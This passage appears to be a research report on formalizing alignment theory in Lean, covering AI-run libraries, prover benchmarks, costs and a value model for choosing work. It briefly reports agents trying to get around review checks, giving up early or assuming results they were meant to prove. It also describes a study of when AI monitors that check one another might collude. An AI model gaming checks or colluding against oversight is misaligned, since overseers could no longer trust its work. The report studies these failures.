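The theorem that two copies of DupocBot cooperate is a recent research result. The organizers advise people with such results to have their agents send the foundational parts to Tau Ceti and to publish the result itself in a separate project that depends on it. The obvious part for Duclaux and colleagues to send would be the bound on proof lengths, which is 96,000 lines long and would need at least 32 requests. But the code uses *Foundation*, and Tau Ceti builds on Mathlib, so agents would first have to add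 a good deal of formal arithmetic.

The rule is less clear about logical induction, which is ten years old but unfamiliar to most graduate students in mathematics. The organizers would probably regard it as a specialist theory and leave it to a downstream project. The expected-utility theorem has a better chance of being included, because graduate students in economics learn it.

### Lean Pool keeps projects separate

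Lean Pool is an archive of complete formalizations written by people or AI agents. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) reports 211 projects with 3.2 million lines. People wrote the proofs in 70 projects, AI wrote them in 102, and 39 are mixed. Ilin wrote one page of the paper and AI produced nearly all of the rest, so the figures deserve some caution, although they come from the project's own records.

To join the archive, a project must formalize known, named results without `sorry` or any axioms beyond Lean's standard three. It needs an open licence and a card that lists its authors and sources and states its main theorems in ordinary language. It can keep its own definitions, even if another project in the archive defines the same thing differently. Duclaux and colleagues' game theory could probably meet these conditions after some technical changes. The archive already contains Gödel's incompleteness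 theorems and provability logic, presumably from *Foundation*, and a learning theory result about when a program can learn to generate a language from examples.

All the projects share one version of Lean and Mathlib, which agents update. Ilin's records give an idea of how much work this saves the original authors:

| Update of Lean | Projects tested | Projects that stopped compiling |
|---|---|---|
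| 4.30.0-rc2 to 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 |
| 4.31.0-rc1 to 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 |
| 4.32.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 |
| 4.33.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 |
| 4.33.0-rc2 to 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 |
| 4.34.0-rc1 to 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 |

In four of the six updates, more than half of the projects broke. A project counts as broken if it has a single error, so many of the repairs may have been small. Still, anyone keeping an alignment project current would have faced repairs every month or two. With Lean Pool, they could leave most of this work to the archive's agents and would mainly have to check that the repairs didn't change the meaning of their statements.

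### "Merely true"

Morrison and Commelin go further by proposing a library without human review. They call it "merely true" because its only standard is that Lean accepts the proofs. Duplicate definitions, narrow theorems and missing documentation would be acceptable. According to the README quoted by thequantummilkman, only accounts with an identifiable owner could contribute, and contributors could rewrite or delete anyone's work. People who got into edit wars would face increasingly long suspensions.

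| | Who reviews contributions | What happens when an update breaks a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | Contributors repair it before the update |
| Tau Ceti | AI agents, using rubrics that people write | Agents repair it before the update |
| Lean Pool | AI models, with maintainers overseeing the merges | Agents repair it as part of the update |
| "Merely true" | Nobody | Managers delete the file until someone restores it |

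For alignment, "merely true" would be a poor place to keep a definition that other researchers rely on. Another contributor's agent could change the definition of a logical inductor without needing anyone's approval, as long as the library still compiled. "Merely true" might be good enough for a lemma such as Zhang's formula for conditional expectation, where the statement and Mathlib's definitions show exactly what has been proved.

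### How agents turned textbooks into a library

Rammal and colleagues' account of their system, AutoformBot, shows in some detail how agents can build a library. They mostly used Claude Opus 4.6, in several roles:

1. An orchestrator reads the textbook and makes a list of tasks, noting which definitions and theorems depend on which.
2. Workers take tasks whose prerequisites are finished. Each has a separate copy of the code, and several can race to prove the same theorem.
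3. Reviewers inspect the results and approve or reject them.
4. If a task fails, another agent studies the attempt and writes advice that the next worker has to read.
5. After each merge, three judges score the affected statements for faithfulness to the book, soundness of the proof and quality of the code. Each fault they find becomes a new task.

Rammal and colleagues found that the orchestrator's answers got worse over dozens of planning rounds, so they had fresh agents analyze failures instead. Workers sometimes tried to get around the checks. In their slides, Rammal and colleagues add that agents often kept repeating a proof strategy that didn't work, or gave up as soon as they found that some background theory was missing.

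The resulting library, Atlas, had over 45,000 declarations in May 2026, and a second version had about 85,000 by the time of the census. Rammal and colleagues count a theorem as a success if its statement is faithful and its own proof is complete, even if that proof uses another theorem from the book whose proof is unfinished. They also let agents assume results that the textbook states without proof. Anyone using an Atlas theorem should therefore run `#print axioms` on it first.

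Rammal and colleagues conclude that formalizing the core of graduate mathematics is now economically feasible, though their slides list computing costs among the limitations. They add that agents formalized most books in isolation, which risks duplication, and that people will have to standardize and integrate the results. They give one example of reuse, in which material from Atlas helped solve a Fourier series problem from Lean's official evaluation set.

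Companies have since produced much more code. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the text of a lecture, reports that Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, in about 14 million lines of Lean. The startup Axiom Math announced that its agents had formalized the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that they turned about 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines, or roughly 2,000 lines a page.

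These projects all started from mathematics that experts had been checking for years. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* would be harder to work from. It contains a mistake about the set of policies, so an AI judge that compared the Lean code with the text might reject the correct definition. When the code and the text disagree about an unsettled theory, someone has to decide which is wrong.

### From single theorems to whole theories

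Min, He and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, argue that AI researchers should work on formalizing whole theories, including the definitions, lemmas and notation, where most have worked on translating single statements. They illustrate this with Euclidean geometry, which they divide into four layers:

- Layer 0 has the basic objects, such as points, and the axioms about them.
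- Layer 1 has definitions that build on these, such as angles and triangles.
- Layer 2 has notation, lemmas and tools for writing proofs.
- Layer 3 has the theorems that people actually want, such as Pythagoras's.

The best method they know of correctly translates 71.4% of the statements in layer 3 once people have written the other three layers. They add that no current method attempts the lower layers. Rammal and colleagues' agents do write definitions, so that claim is no longer quite true, but these agents could start from everything in Mathlib.

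Mathlib and Tau Ceti can provide most of the lower layers for Brouwer's theorem, but they contain nothing like the traders or causal laws used in alignment theory. A model that translated every statement in layer 3 perfectly would therefore still lack the definitions it needs to formalize a theorem about logical inductors.

Min and colleagues also explain why progress is hard to measure. Even human formalizations of single statements contain many mistakes. Other researchers corrected 118 of the 371 problems in ProofNet, a standard test set. No such test set exists for whole theories. One automatic method checks whether two formal statements mean the same thing. Of the pairs it marks as equivalent, 98% are, but it recognizes only 48% of all equivalent pairs. It also needs a correct formal statement to compare with, which nobody has for most of alignment theory.

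### Can people trust the definitions?

Tau Ceti's organizers accept that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first. They are working on tools that help people check long chains of definitions quickly. They also expect trust to grow as agents prove more theorems about each definition and connect it to other parts of mathematics, which is how mathematicians come to trust results on paper.

This should work well for Brouwer's theorem, which has many known consequences. If the definition of a convex set were wrong, some standard theorem about convex sets would probably fail. It works less well for definitions that are too strong. Suppose an agent had added Li's axioms, which rule out every strict preference, to a library. Agents could easily have proved hundreds of theorems from them, and would have discovered the mistake only when one tried to construct an example with a strict preference.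 A roadmap can guard against this by including examples and converses as well as theorems.

The AI reviewers might catch such mistakes first, since their rubrics include a check for vacuous statements. It is unclear how often they succeed. The models that Xie and colleagues tested were poor at telling which of Mathlib's pull requests were ready, but they were judging readiness for Mathlib and did not have Tau Ceti's rubrics. Tau Ceti keeps a public archive of its AI reviews, and the organizers have prototypes that use human and AI judges to compare reviews. If they publish results, alignment researchers will have a much better idea of how far to rely on this kind of review.

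Since people do not read the proofs, the library also depends heavily on Lean's kernel. The Lean FRO is adding checks to make the kernel more robust, and plans simple commands that recheck a project with independently written kernels. It also runs Palomar, a registry that checks proofs and records the exact statement each one proves, in a fixed version of the code. An alignment project could register its main theorems there, whichever library it builds on.

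People in other fields have proposed reviewing the statements and leaving only the proofs to machines. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) recommends this for AutoIP, a library about inverse problems, and argues that the field's own community should do the reviewing. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for research on economics and computation, in which people check that the statements from each paper are right but nobody validates the supporting code that the papers share. Either model would suit alignment theory better than fully automatic review, because it has few theorems and a wrong definition could mislead people for a long time. For definitions that several papers share, such as a logical inductor, AutoIP's stricter rule seems safer.

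### Is the code good enough to reuse?

Asher and Pellegrino compared the structure of AI-written and human-written libraries. Some of their figures are:

| | Mathlib | Tau Ceti | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline claims per theorem | 0.21 | 0.89 | 3.22 |
| Private declarations | 1.1% | 14.0% | 37.1% |
| Instances | 10.7% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Declarations that another file uses | 29% | 42% | 14% |

An inline claim is a fact proved inside a longer proof, so other proofs can't use it. Mathlib contributors would more often make it a separate lemma. A private declaration can be used only within its own file. An instance registers an object as a member of a general class. For example, once someone registers the space of credal sets as a metric space, all of Mathlib's theorems about metric spaces apply to it automatically.

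By the first three measures, Tau Ceti is harder to build on than Mathlib but easier than Atlas. On the fourth, it is ahead of both, though Mathlib also states many results for outside users that nothing within the library needs. Tau Ceti's lead over Atlas may come from its roadmaps and its rubrics on reuse, but Asher and Pellegrino did not test this. Part of the gap between Tau Ceti and Mathlib may have little to do with AI. Mathlib's contributors keep an archive of one-off proofs outside the main library, and these have 0.89 inline claims per theorem too. But only 3.3% of the archive's declarations are private, so the purpose of the code doesn't explain the whole gap. Asher and Pellegrino add that nobody has shown whether such figures match what maintainers mean by quality.

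The organizers respond to complaints about poor curation by saying that they want correct, reusable code and are not trying to curate. They leave clarity and elegance to Mathlib, and think a rough version in Tau Ceti doesn't prevent anyone from writing a better one elsewhere. This is a reasonable position for alignment researchers, who mostly need a theorem they can cite and would rarely read its proof.

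So far, there is little reuse to judge by. In November 2026, the *TauCeti* page on the package index Reservoir listed nine packages that depend on the library. None is about alignment, and four are Tau Ceti's own roadmaps and projects connected with the Lean FRO.

### Who pays for the agents

Contributors to Tau Ceti pay for the models that write their code. The organizers have been paying for some of the reviews without a real budget, and want large contributors to pay for reviewing in the future. They admit that these costs could exclude researchers without funding, and say they are not sure what to do about it. The possibilities they mention include cheaper open models and public grants.

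The price of AI review varies widely in Lean Pool's records. The median was $0.20 for 285 reports from its first review service and $89.03 for six reports from a newer one. The second figure is an estimate of what the same use of the model would have cost at standard rates. The project has since paused the newer service.

Tau Ceti's 6.5 million lines would take over 2,100 pull requests of the maximum size. Reviewing them all once would cost about $430 at the lower price and about $190,000 at the higher one. The actual cost depends on the models and on how many rounds each request needs. Reviewing two requests with Brouwer's theorem would cost less than $200 per round even at the higher price, so an alignment researcher who wanted a few missing theorems could probably afford them. At that price, a theory the size of the bound on proof lengths would cost about $2,850 per round of review, plus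 the cost of writing it.

### A roadmap from an alignment researcher

In Tau Ceti, people mainly decide what to formalize, in what order, and with which definitions. The organizers say this takes deep expertise in every subject, and that people are still learning how to write roadmaps from which agents produce good code. Min and colleagues similarly say that experts need a lot of time to break a theory into small enough steps for a blueprint, the detailed plan that people write for an AI prover.

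An alignment researcher can submit a roadmap, as long as it covers foundational mathematics. The organizers expect many roadmaps to come from people who need the results for frontier projects. The best candidate is probably a roadmap on fixed-point theorems for set-valued maps, from Brouwer's theorem to the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's. It should specify which Mathlib definitions to use and list a few applications to prove as tests, such as the existence of equilibria in games. The last step could be the exact form of the theorem used in the proof about reflective oracles.

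Agents can start on the roadmap after human reviewers approve it. By default, they choose a roadmap area at random, so progress might be slow if the researcher relied on other people's agents. The researcher could instead run an agent that takes new work only from this roadmap. That agent would also do its share of the library's maintenance and reviewing. Writing the roadmap might take a specialist days or weeks, much less time than writing the proofs by hand.

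Alignment theory would need a separate library. Epsilon Eridani, one of the nine packages that depend on Tau Ceti, also builds on the physics library PhysLib. As in Tau Ceti, people write the roadmaps and rubrics and AI does the rest. Someone could set up an alignment library the same way, using Mathlib and Tau Ceti for the general mathematics. Its roadmaps would have to define logical inductors and causal laws, and only a few people could write or review them.

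## What AI theorem provers gain from each kind of work

An AI agent that proves theorems for Tau Ceti or for an alignment project can use existing formal mathematics in four ways:

- A model can train on it, and so learn how to write Lean and which facts have names.
- During a proof, the model can search it for a useful lemma.
- People can state new goals with its definitions.
- A proof can refer to a finished theorem instead of repeating a long argument.

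Mathlib does all of this for standard mathematics. A formalization of alignment theory mainly provides definitions, along with theorems that later work on the same theory can use.

### One exercise with and without a library

An exercise in Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I* is about backwards induction. If a property P holds for n, and P holds for m whenever it holds for m + 1, then P holds for every m ≤ n.

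Mathlib already contains this principle as `Nat.decreasingInduction`, so a prover can finish the exercise in one line. Tao builds the natural numbers from scratch instead. Writing S(k) for the number after k, he defines addition by the rules 0 + m = m and S(k) + m = S(k + m). He defines m ≤ n to mean that n = m + a for some a. A prover that has only these definitions needs three steps:

1. Prove m + 0 = m by induction on m, since the rules only cover 0 on the left.
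2. Prove m + S(a) = S(m) + a, also by induction on m.
3. Prove by induction on a that, for every m, P(m) holds if P(m + a) does. Step 1 covers a = 0. For the next case, suppose P(m + S(a)) holds. By step 2, this is P(S(m) + a), so P(S(m)) holds by the induction hypothesis, and P(m) follows.

None of these steps is difficult, but a prover could fail at any of them. The difference is much larger for the market maker in logical induction, which relies on Brouwer's theorem. A prover can apply the theorem in a few lines if it is in a library, but otherwise has to do something like Lyu and Li's whole 4,768-line project first.

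### Error messages, memory and search

In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) tested the value of library search for AxProverBase, a simple proving agent. They added the agent's parts one at a time and ran each version on 100 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. All versions used Claude Opus 4.5.

Sending Lean's error messages back to the model so it could correct its proof helped most. A memory of earlier attempts came second, and tools for searching Mathlib and the web came third. Without any of these parts, each of the models compared solved only about 5% of the problems in 20 separate attempts. The complete agent, with more time to think, solved 54.7% of the full Putnam collection in a single run.

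The design of the memory mattered too. When the model kept its own notes, it proved 7% more theorems on average than when it saw its last five attempts, and the total cost was 20% lower.

Search probably helped the agent get names right. Errors from references to nonexistent names fell by 53% between the version with only error messages and the complete agent. But memory and search may both have contributed to that drop, and the search tools covered the web as well as Mathlib.

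Even without search, the model could use any Mathlib lemma it had memorized during training. The experiment therefore measures the value of looking lemmas up, which may be much smaller than the value of having them in the library. For example, a prover that needed Brouwer's theorem would not benefit from searching a library that lacks it.

### Training compared with retrieval

In *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?*, Nabi, Vogl and Nabi (2026) compared search with training. They used two sizes of the general model Qwen3 and two versions of Goedel-Prover, which other researchers had made by training those models on Lean proofs. Each model had up to 32 attempts at each of 488 competition problems, revising its proof after every failure.

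| Model size and help | General model | Trained on Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, no help | 6.8% | 42.0% |
| 8 billion parameters, Mathlib search | 6.4% | 41.8% |
| 32 billion parameters, no help | 12.7% | 48.6% |
| 32 billion parameters, Mathlib search | 12.7% | 48.2% |

Training on Lean added about 35 percentage points, while Mathlib search added nothing. But the search tool was crude and only matched the beginnings of theorem names, so it could easily miss a relevant lemma with an unexpected name. Competition problems also depend less on specialized lemmas than research proofs do.

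Nabi and colleagues also gave the models a map of relations between 364 basic theorems and definitions. The smaller Goedel-Prover solved 14 more problems with this map, but the larger general model solved 14 fewer. The extra text may have hindered a model that could solve the problems without it.

The 35 points don't measure Mathlib's value as training data. In some rounds of its training, Goedel-Prover wrote proofs, Lean checked them, and the correct ones became new training data. For this method, a large supply of suitable problems may be as useful as a large supply of human proofs.

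Small projects can contribute to training too. Kumarappan, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *LeanAgent*, took a model that selects lemmas, already trained on Mathlib, and trained it further on 23 separate Lean projects in turn. Their system proved 21 of 29 unfinished theorems from a Lean textbook's exercises, compared with 14 for the original model, and 24.4% of 406 competition problems, compared with 20.9%. The textbook gain came entirely from a second round of attempts after all the training, so the extra attempts may explain part of it. The models are also old now. Still, the experiment suggests that even a small alignment repository could help a prover find the right lemmas for further work in that repository.

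### Definitions that Mathlib lacks

Alignment theory needs provers that can work with definitions they have never seen. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 150 exercises from the Lean version of Tao's textbook. It states each exercise once with Tao's definitions, which are included in the prompt, and once with Mathlib's. People with Lean experience compared the two versions and corrected 33 of the translations.

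| Model | Attempts | Mathlib's definitions | Tao's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 69% | 41% |
| The same, without written reasoning | 128 | 55% | 38% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 71% | 37% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 73% | 49% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 50% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 65% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 61% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 70% | 47% |

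The specialized provers in the first five rows lost 26 percentage points on average, and the general models in the last three rows lost between 13 and 23. The general models had fewer attempts, so their success rates are not directly comparable with those of the specialized provers, but each model attempted both versions under the same conditions.

The loss grew with the number of unfamiliar definitions. On exercises that needed none, the specialized provers did almost equally well on both versions. On exercises that needed ten or more, they solved 53% with Mathlib's definitions and 6% with Tao's. A theorem about DupocBot depends on ten new definitions, besides those in *Foundation*.

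On the backwards induction exercise, the larger Goedel-Prover found a proof in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's definitions and in none with Tao's. This gap combines two difficulties, since with Tao's definitions the model had to work with an unfamiliar kind of number and had no ready-made lemmas about it. The lack of lemmas is easier to fix. If an alignment project proves the basic lemmas about its definitions and gives them to the prover, later theorems should become easier to prove, even if the definitions are still absent from Mathlib.

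Mathlib's definitions can be harder for AI provers to work with than elementary ones. In an exercise on limits, DeepSeek-Prover found two proofs in 128 attempts with Tao's elementary definition and none with Mathlib's more abstract one. An alignment project whose only goal is quick proofs may therefore benefit from some elementary definitions, although it would lose the direct connection to Mathlib's theorems.

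All these models date from 2025, and newer agents seem to do much better. AI agents completed most of the proofs in *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* and in Duclaux and colleagues' project, although Mathlib has no definitions for the programs involved. Neither project tested the same problems with familiar definitions, so it is unclear how much, if at all, unfamiliar definitions still hinder agents.

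Newer tests also resemble real projects more closely. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) includes a project's own definitions and lemmas in its prompts. *AutoformBench* (2026) tells agents that building theory missing from Mathlib is part of the task, and if an agent reports failure before using 10% of its budget, it is told to keep working. An agent that can build missing theory depends less on someone having formalized it in advance, but building it still adds time and computing costs.

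### The cost of formalizing a paper

Nikhil Garg's experience with *EconCSLib* gives an idea of these costs. By June 2026, Garg had used OpenAI's Codex agents to formalize 11 papers in economics and computation completely and three partially, without writing any Lean himself. Each paper took a little less than a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription.

At normal usage prices, the models would have cost about $16,400 for 13 papers and about five more in progress, or roughly $900 per paper if the unfinished ones are counted as whole. OpenAI provided the subscription for free.

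Garg gave the agents more than 2,000 prompts in about six weeks. Many only told them to continue, but others required knowledge of the mathematics. For example, an agent might assume an intermediate result that it was supposed to prove. One agent wrote long proofs to avoid dividing by zero because it had not noticed that the paper's assumptions already ruled out a zero denominator. Several times, an agent tried to prove that a statement always holds when the intended claim was only that it holds with probability 1.

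Some papers need far more code than others. The code for Gale and Shapley's paper on stable marriage has only 388 lines of its own, because most of its groundwork has moved into *EconCSLib*'s shared section on matching, which a later paper also uses. Two papers that use a lot of continuous probability each took more than 125,000 lines. Garg hopes that formalizing a paper will take less work as the shared library grows.

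Missing general mathematics is also why three papers are incomplete. Two need results about computational complexity, as logical induction does, and the third needs a general theory for estimating certain integrals. Garg describes four ways to deal with such a gap: wait for another library, assume the result, prove it, or find a proof that avoids it. Duclaux and colleagues first assumed their bound on proof lengths and later proved it.

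The translations of the 14 papers contain 293 definitions and statements for review, and people have looked at only ten. AI judges approved 290, but the judges were Codex agents, like the translators, and may make the same mistakes.

The human reviewers marked two of their ten statements as uncertain because those statements depended on *EconCSLib*'s own definitions of convexity and of a global minimum. Mathlib has a well-tested definition of a convex function, `ConvexOn`. A statement that used it would have been easier to approve, even if the proof had been just as long. The instructions in *AIProver* (2026) require agents to look for a library definition of each property in a theorem, read it, and use it only if it matches the text's meaning exactly.

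The computing costs of formalizing an alignment paper therefore look affordable. Someone who knows the theory would still have to steer the agents and read the formal statements. Those statements would probably be harder to judge than Garg's, since fewer of their terms have settled meanings.

### Models that remember an old Mathlib

When Mathlib changes, what a model learned about it in training can become outdated. Requena and colleagues recorded the first error in each failed proof. Imports of files that Lean could not find made up 56% of these errors for Gemini 3 Flash and 33% for Gemini 3 Pro. The models often used parts of older versions of Lean and Mathlib or made up files, although the prompt named the right versions and search was available. The share was only about 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4% for Opus 4.5, so a good model can largely avoid the problem.

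Requena and colleagues warn that specialized provers may soon stop being practical because Lean and Mathlib change so quickly. Someone would have to retrain such a prover, or correct its mistakes, whenever enough names changed. A general model with search tools adapts more easily. The agent in *AIProver* works with a fixed version of Lean and can search the source code of the matching Mathlib version, which is the safest way to find a lemma's name.

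If an alignment project keeps an old version of Mathlib, a new model may use names introduced after the project began. Letting the model search the old source code should prevent most of these errors and takes very little effort.

### What alignment statements add

Formal alignment theory adds little training data by volume. The largest project, by Duclaux and colleagues, is about 7% as long as Mathlib and 2.4% as long as Tau Ceti, and consists mostly of general logic.

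Its definitions are more valuable, because people need them to state a theorem before a prover can try to prove it. *FATE* (2025), a set of test problems in advanced algebra, could use Lean because Mathlib already had the necessary definitions, which many other proof assistants lack. AxProverBase solved 98%, 66% and 24% of the problems at its three levels of difficulty. To run such a test on logical induction today, researchers would first have to write formal definitions of traders and markets.

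*Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (Xie, Dou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar benefit from set theory in Rocq, another proof assistant. When the agent later worked on the axiom of choice, it reused the existing definitions and built new ones on them, such as chains and choice functions. The researchers did not measure how much this helped.

Once the definitions exist, alignment theory can supply targets for proof search. Duclaux and colleagues' nine undecided matches are good examples, since Lean could check an AI prover's answers without a human judge. But they depend on an open problem in logic, so a prover may need to make a new discovery to settle them. Easier theorems would be more useful for measuring progress, such as the outcomes of matches between newly invented programs, which no model can have seen in training.

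A prover can also test definitions. For Li's version of the expected-utility theorem, someone could have asked an AI model to prove that the axioms allow no strict preferences. The proof is short, and finding it would have exposed the faulty continuity axiom before anyone built on it. Kumarappan and colleagues found similar problems by accident, when some of their system's proofs relied on unintended features of the projects' code, which then needed fixing. Testing definitions may be one of the best uses of AI provers for alignment, because few people are available to read the definitions closely.

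### Speeding up AI in general

People who worry about rapid AI progress have a reason to hesitate before extending general libraries. AI companies can use Mathlib as freely as alignment researchers can. A larger library gives their models more training material and more theorems to use, and Lean can check any number of proof attempts automatically. If better mathematical reasoning carries over to programming and AI research, improving the library could lead to dangerous systems sooner. A formal definition of a logical inductor would help these companies much less.

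Theoretical alignment research is itself mathematics, so it can also benefit from AI theorem provers. It has few researchers and reviewers, so automated proofs and checks may help it more than they help larger fields. Requena and colleagues expect better provers to speed up science and to help AI systems give evidence for their answers that a computer can check. Such evidence could help people supervise systems that reason better than they do. Requena and colleagues add that a wrong formal statement can create false confidence, which would be especially harmful in alignment.

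The two sides disagree mainly about how much a better library improves AI outside formal mathematics. The experiments with provers suggest that a single theorem adds very little there. Adding Brouwer's theorem would help people who need it, such as game theorists and anyone formalizing logical induction, but Nabi and colleagues' results give no reason to expect that more lemmas to search would broadly improve reasoning. Lyu and Li's proof is only about 0.03% as long as the Lean code that Axiom Math announced for the Stacks Project.

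Much of the recent progress in AI theorem proving seems to have come from better general models. AxProverBase solved 54.7% of the Putnam collection with a model that Requena and colleagues had not trained further on Lean. Goedel-Prover, which was further trained on Lean, solved 13% in 184 attempts. TaoBench also supports this view, because Lean training carried over poorly even to familiar mathematics with different definitions. But general models have probably learned from Mathlib too, and none of these experiments tested whether practice with formal proofs makes a model better at AI research.

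There is also little evidence about how much alignment gains in comparison, beyond the game-theory formalization and the mixed experience of the researcher who had Claude check theorems about trust.

The objection is therefore weak against filling a particular gap for an alignment theorem, but stronger against a large effort to produce formal problems for training AI models. Every developer could use those problems immediately, whereas alignment theory would benefit only to the extent that people had written down alignment theorems for the resulting models to prove.

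## Comparing the two uses of the same effort

Suppose a researcher has a few weeks free. That is enough time either to prove Brouwer's fixed-point theorem for a general library, or to define a logical inductor in Lean and prove some basic facts about it. A simple formula puts both choices on the same scale:

value = (1 − a)(d + r × s) − m

- a is the chance that others would soon do the same work anyway.
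- d is the direct value of the result to alignment research.
- r is the number of later alignment projects that reuse it.
- s is the effort it saves each of those projects.
- m is the upkeep that alignment researchers have to do themselves.

All of these except a and r are in person-weeks. A result has a direct value of six if people in the field would give up six person-weeks of other research to have it. The formula multiplies the benefits by 1 − a because work that someone else was about to do adds nothing. It subtracts upkeep in full, since the researcher has to do it either way. It leaves out benefits to other fields, such as the value of Brouwer's theorem to game theorists.

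### An example with invented numbers

All the inputs in this table are invented, and the two jobs take equally long.

| | Brouwer's theorem | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| a, chance that others do it | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| d, direct value | 0 | 6 |
| r, later projects | 4 | 1 |
| s, saving for each | 3 | 2 |
| m, upkeep | 0.2 | 3 |
| Value | 2.2 | 4.2 |

For Brouwer's theorem, the calculation is 0.2 × 12 − 0.2 = 2.2. For the logical inductor, it is 0.9 × 8 − 3 = 4.2.

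Brouwer's theorem has larger benefits than the logical inductor, 12 weeks against 8, and needs much less upkeep. It ranks second only because others will probably prove it anyway. The ranking reverses if the value of *a* for Brouwer's theorem is below about 0.63, if the logical inductor's direct value is below about 3.8 weeks, or if the logical inductor's upkeep is above five weeks.

### Which inputs have evidence behind them

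The high value of a for Brouwer's theorem is the best-supported input. Besides Tan and metakuntyyy, Evan Bailey asked about the theorem on the Lean community's forum in October 2024 and offered to add it to Mathlib. Lyu and Li have since proved it in Lean 4. A second library called *EconCSLib*, which Xiaohui Bei, Jiajun Ma and colleagues built independently of Nikhil Garg's, also contains a finished proof. The two proofs may be related, since both projects include Scarf's theorem and have members at branches of Xiamen University.

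AI provers can now do this kind of work too. Lean's challenge page for Schauder's theorem, which includes Brouwer's as a special case, lists solutions from four AI provers, all dated between 26 May and 1 June 2026. The page also mentions demand for the theorem from people who work on partial differential equations.

However, whether the theorem will reach Mathlib soon depends on what "soon" means. Murphy's proof existed by 2023, but an alignment researcher who decided then to wait for the theorem in Mathlib would have waited at least three years.

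The values of s are guesses, and AI is probably lowering the value for Brouwer's theorem. If an agent can prove the theorem over a weekend, having it in a library may save a project half a week instead of three weeks. The value in the example would then fall from 2.2 to 0.2. A shared definition of a logical inductor mainly saves people from reading and checking a new definition for each paper, and AI has not made that reading and checking much faster.

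There is little evidence about r either. No alignment project seems to use Brouwer's theorem or related theorems in Lean yet, so the estimate of four later projects may be too high. The estimate of one user for the logical inductor is more plausible, because the two researchers who had Claude check theorems about trust could use a shared definition now.

For m, the cases show who has to make the repairs, but not how many weeks of human work the repairs take. If AI agents did nearly all the repairs and upkeep fell to half a week, the logical inductor's value would rise to 6.7.

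### How much a formal theory has helped alignment

The direct value d is the hardest input to estimate. The best evidence comes from experiments that Duclaux and colleagues ran on their formalized game theory to learn when AI agents that are supposed to check one another might collude instead. In their model, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma represents collusion.

The outcomes of the 36 pairings of eight programs define a larger game, in which each player chooses a program. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator loses 1. The larger game has equilibria in which both players always defect, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but it also has equilibria in which they always cooperate. In simulations where successful programs became more common, every population ended up cooperating.

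Duclaux and colleagues then gave each program less information, replacing the opponent's code with a list of probabilities for which program the opponent might be. More information led to more cooperation, except in narrow ranges where the programs knew very little. This suggests that people who have AI agents supervise one another should limit what the agents can find out about each other.

Only part of this value comes from the formalization. Lean checked the outcomes of the pairings but not the simulations, and people could have proved the outcomes on paper and run the same simulations. Two of the 36 outcomes depend on the open problem about proof lengths. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed the opposite answer for these two, 95.9% of the populations still ended up cooperating, so the main result doesn't depend much on details that only formalization would expose. The result does depend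 on eight hand-picked programs, and nobody has shown that real AI agents behave like them.

The direct value of a formalization can also be negative. If other researchers had built on Li's definition of an aligned AI, which reverses human preferences, they would have wasted time.

### General gaps and who else wants them

One argument for working only on alignment theorems is that others will fill the gaps in general libraries. This seems true of Brouwer's theorem and may soon be true of most standard mathematics. The Lean FRO plans to spend the next six months expanding Tau Ceti, which covers foundational mathematics and leaves recent research to others.

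The argument fails for specialist gaps that nobody else is trying to fill. One example is Duclaux and colleagues' bound on proof lengths, which nobody else showed signs of formalizing. Suppose such a gap has a = 0.2 and only two later users, with the other inputs the same as for Brouwer's theorem. Its value is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 = 4.6, slightly more than the logical inductor's. If the result doesn't fit into Mathlib and upkeep rises to one week, the value is 3.8, slightly less. These values are so close that the choice depends on the particular gap.

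Demand from other fields doesn't guarantee that someone will do the work. For two papers in *EconCSLib*, Garg has assumed the missing results about computational complexity, and he is waiting for CSLib to develop further before finishing several others. If everyone who needs a theory of polynomial-time computation waits for someone else to write it, *a* could stay low for years.

A researcher can estimate *a* fairly quickly by looking through Mathlib's open pull requests, Tau Ceti's roadmaps and recent forum discussions. Someone's finished proof or open pull request is much better evidence than a request for the theorem.

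### A theory that came back

An argument for general work is that alignment theory changes too fast to be worth formalizing. Modal agents, which choose their actions based on what can be proved in arithmetic about their opponents, are a good test of this argument. A commenter on *Modal Combat for arbitrary games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, called the study of games between such agents "increasingly deprecated". The commenter thought logical inductors were a better way to study decisions and doubted that the post's work was worth developing further.

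The post itself describes serious problems with modal agents. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. The sensible strategy is to choose at random, but a modal agent cannot do this, because what arithmetic can prove fully determines its action.

Players can still pick a modal agent at random, but the game has no equilibrium even then. The post proves that for any finite set of modal agents, some modal agent for the other player beats them all. There are infinitely many modal agents, but they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so any random choice puts almost all its probability on finitely many of them. The other player can then submit the agent that beats those and win almost every time. The post fixes the lack of an equilibrium by letting agents choose their own probabilities, though it leaves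 open whether good equilibria always exist.

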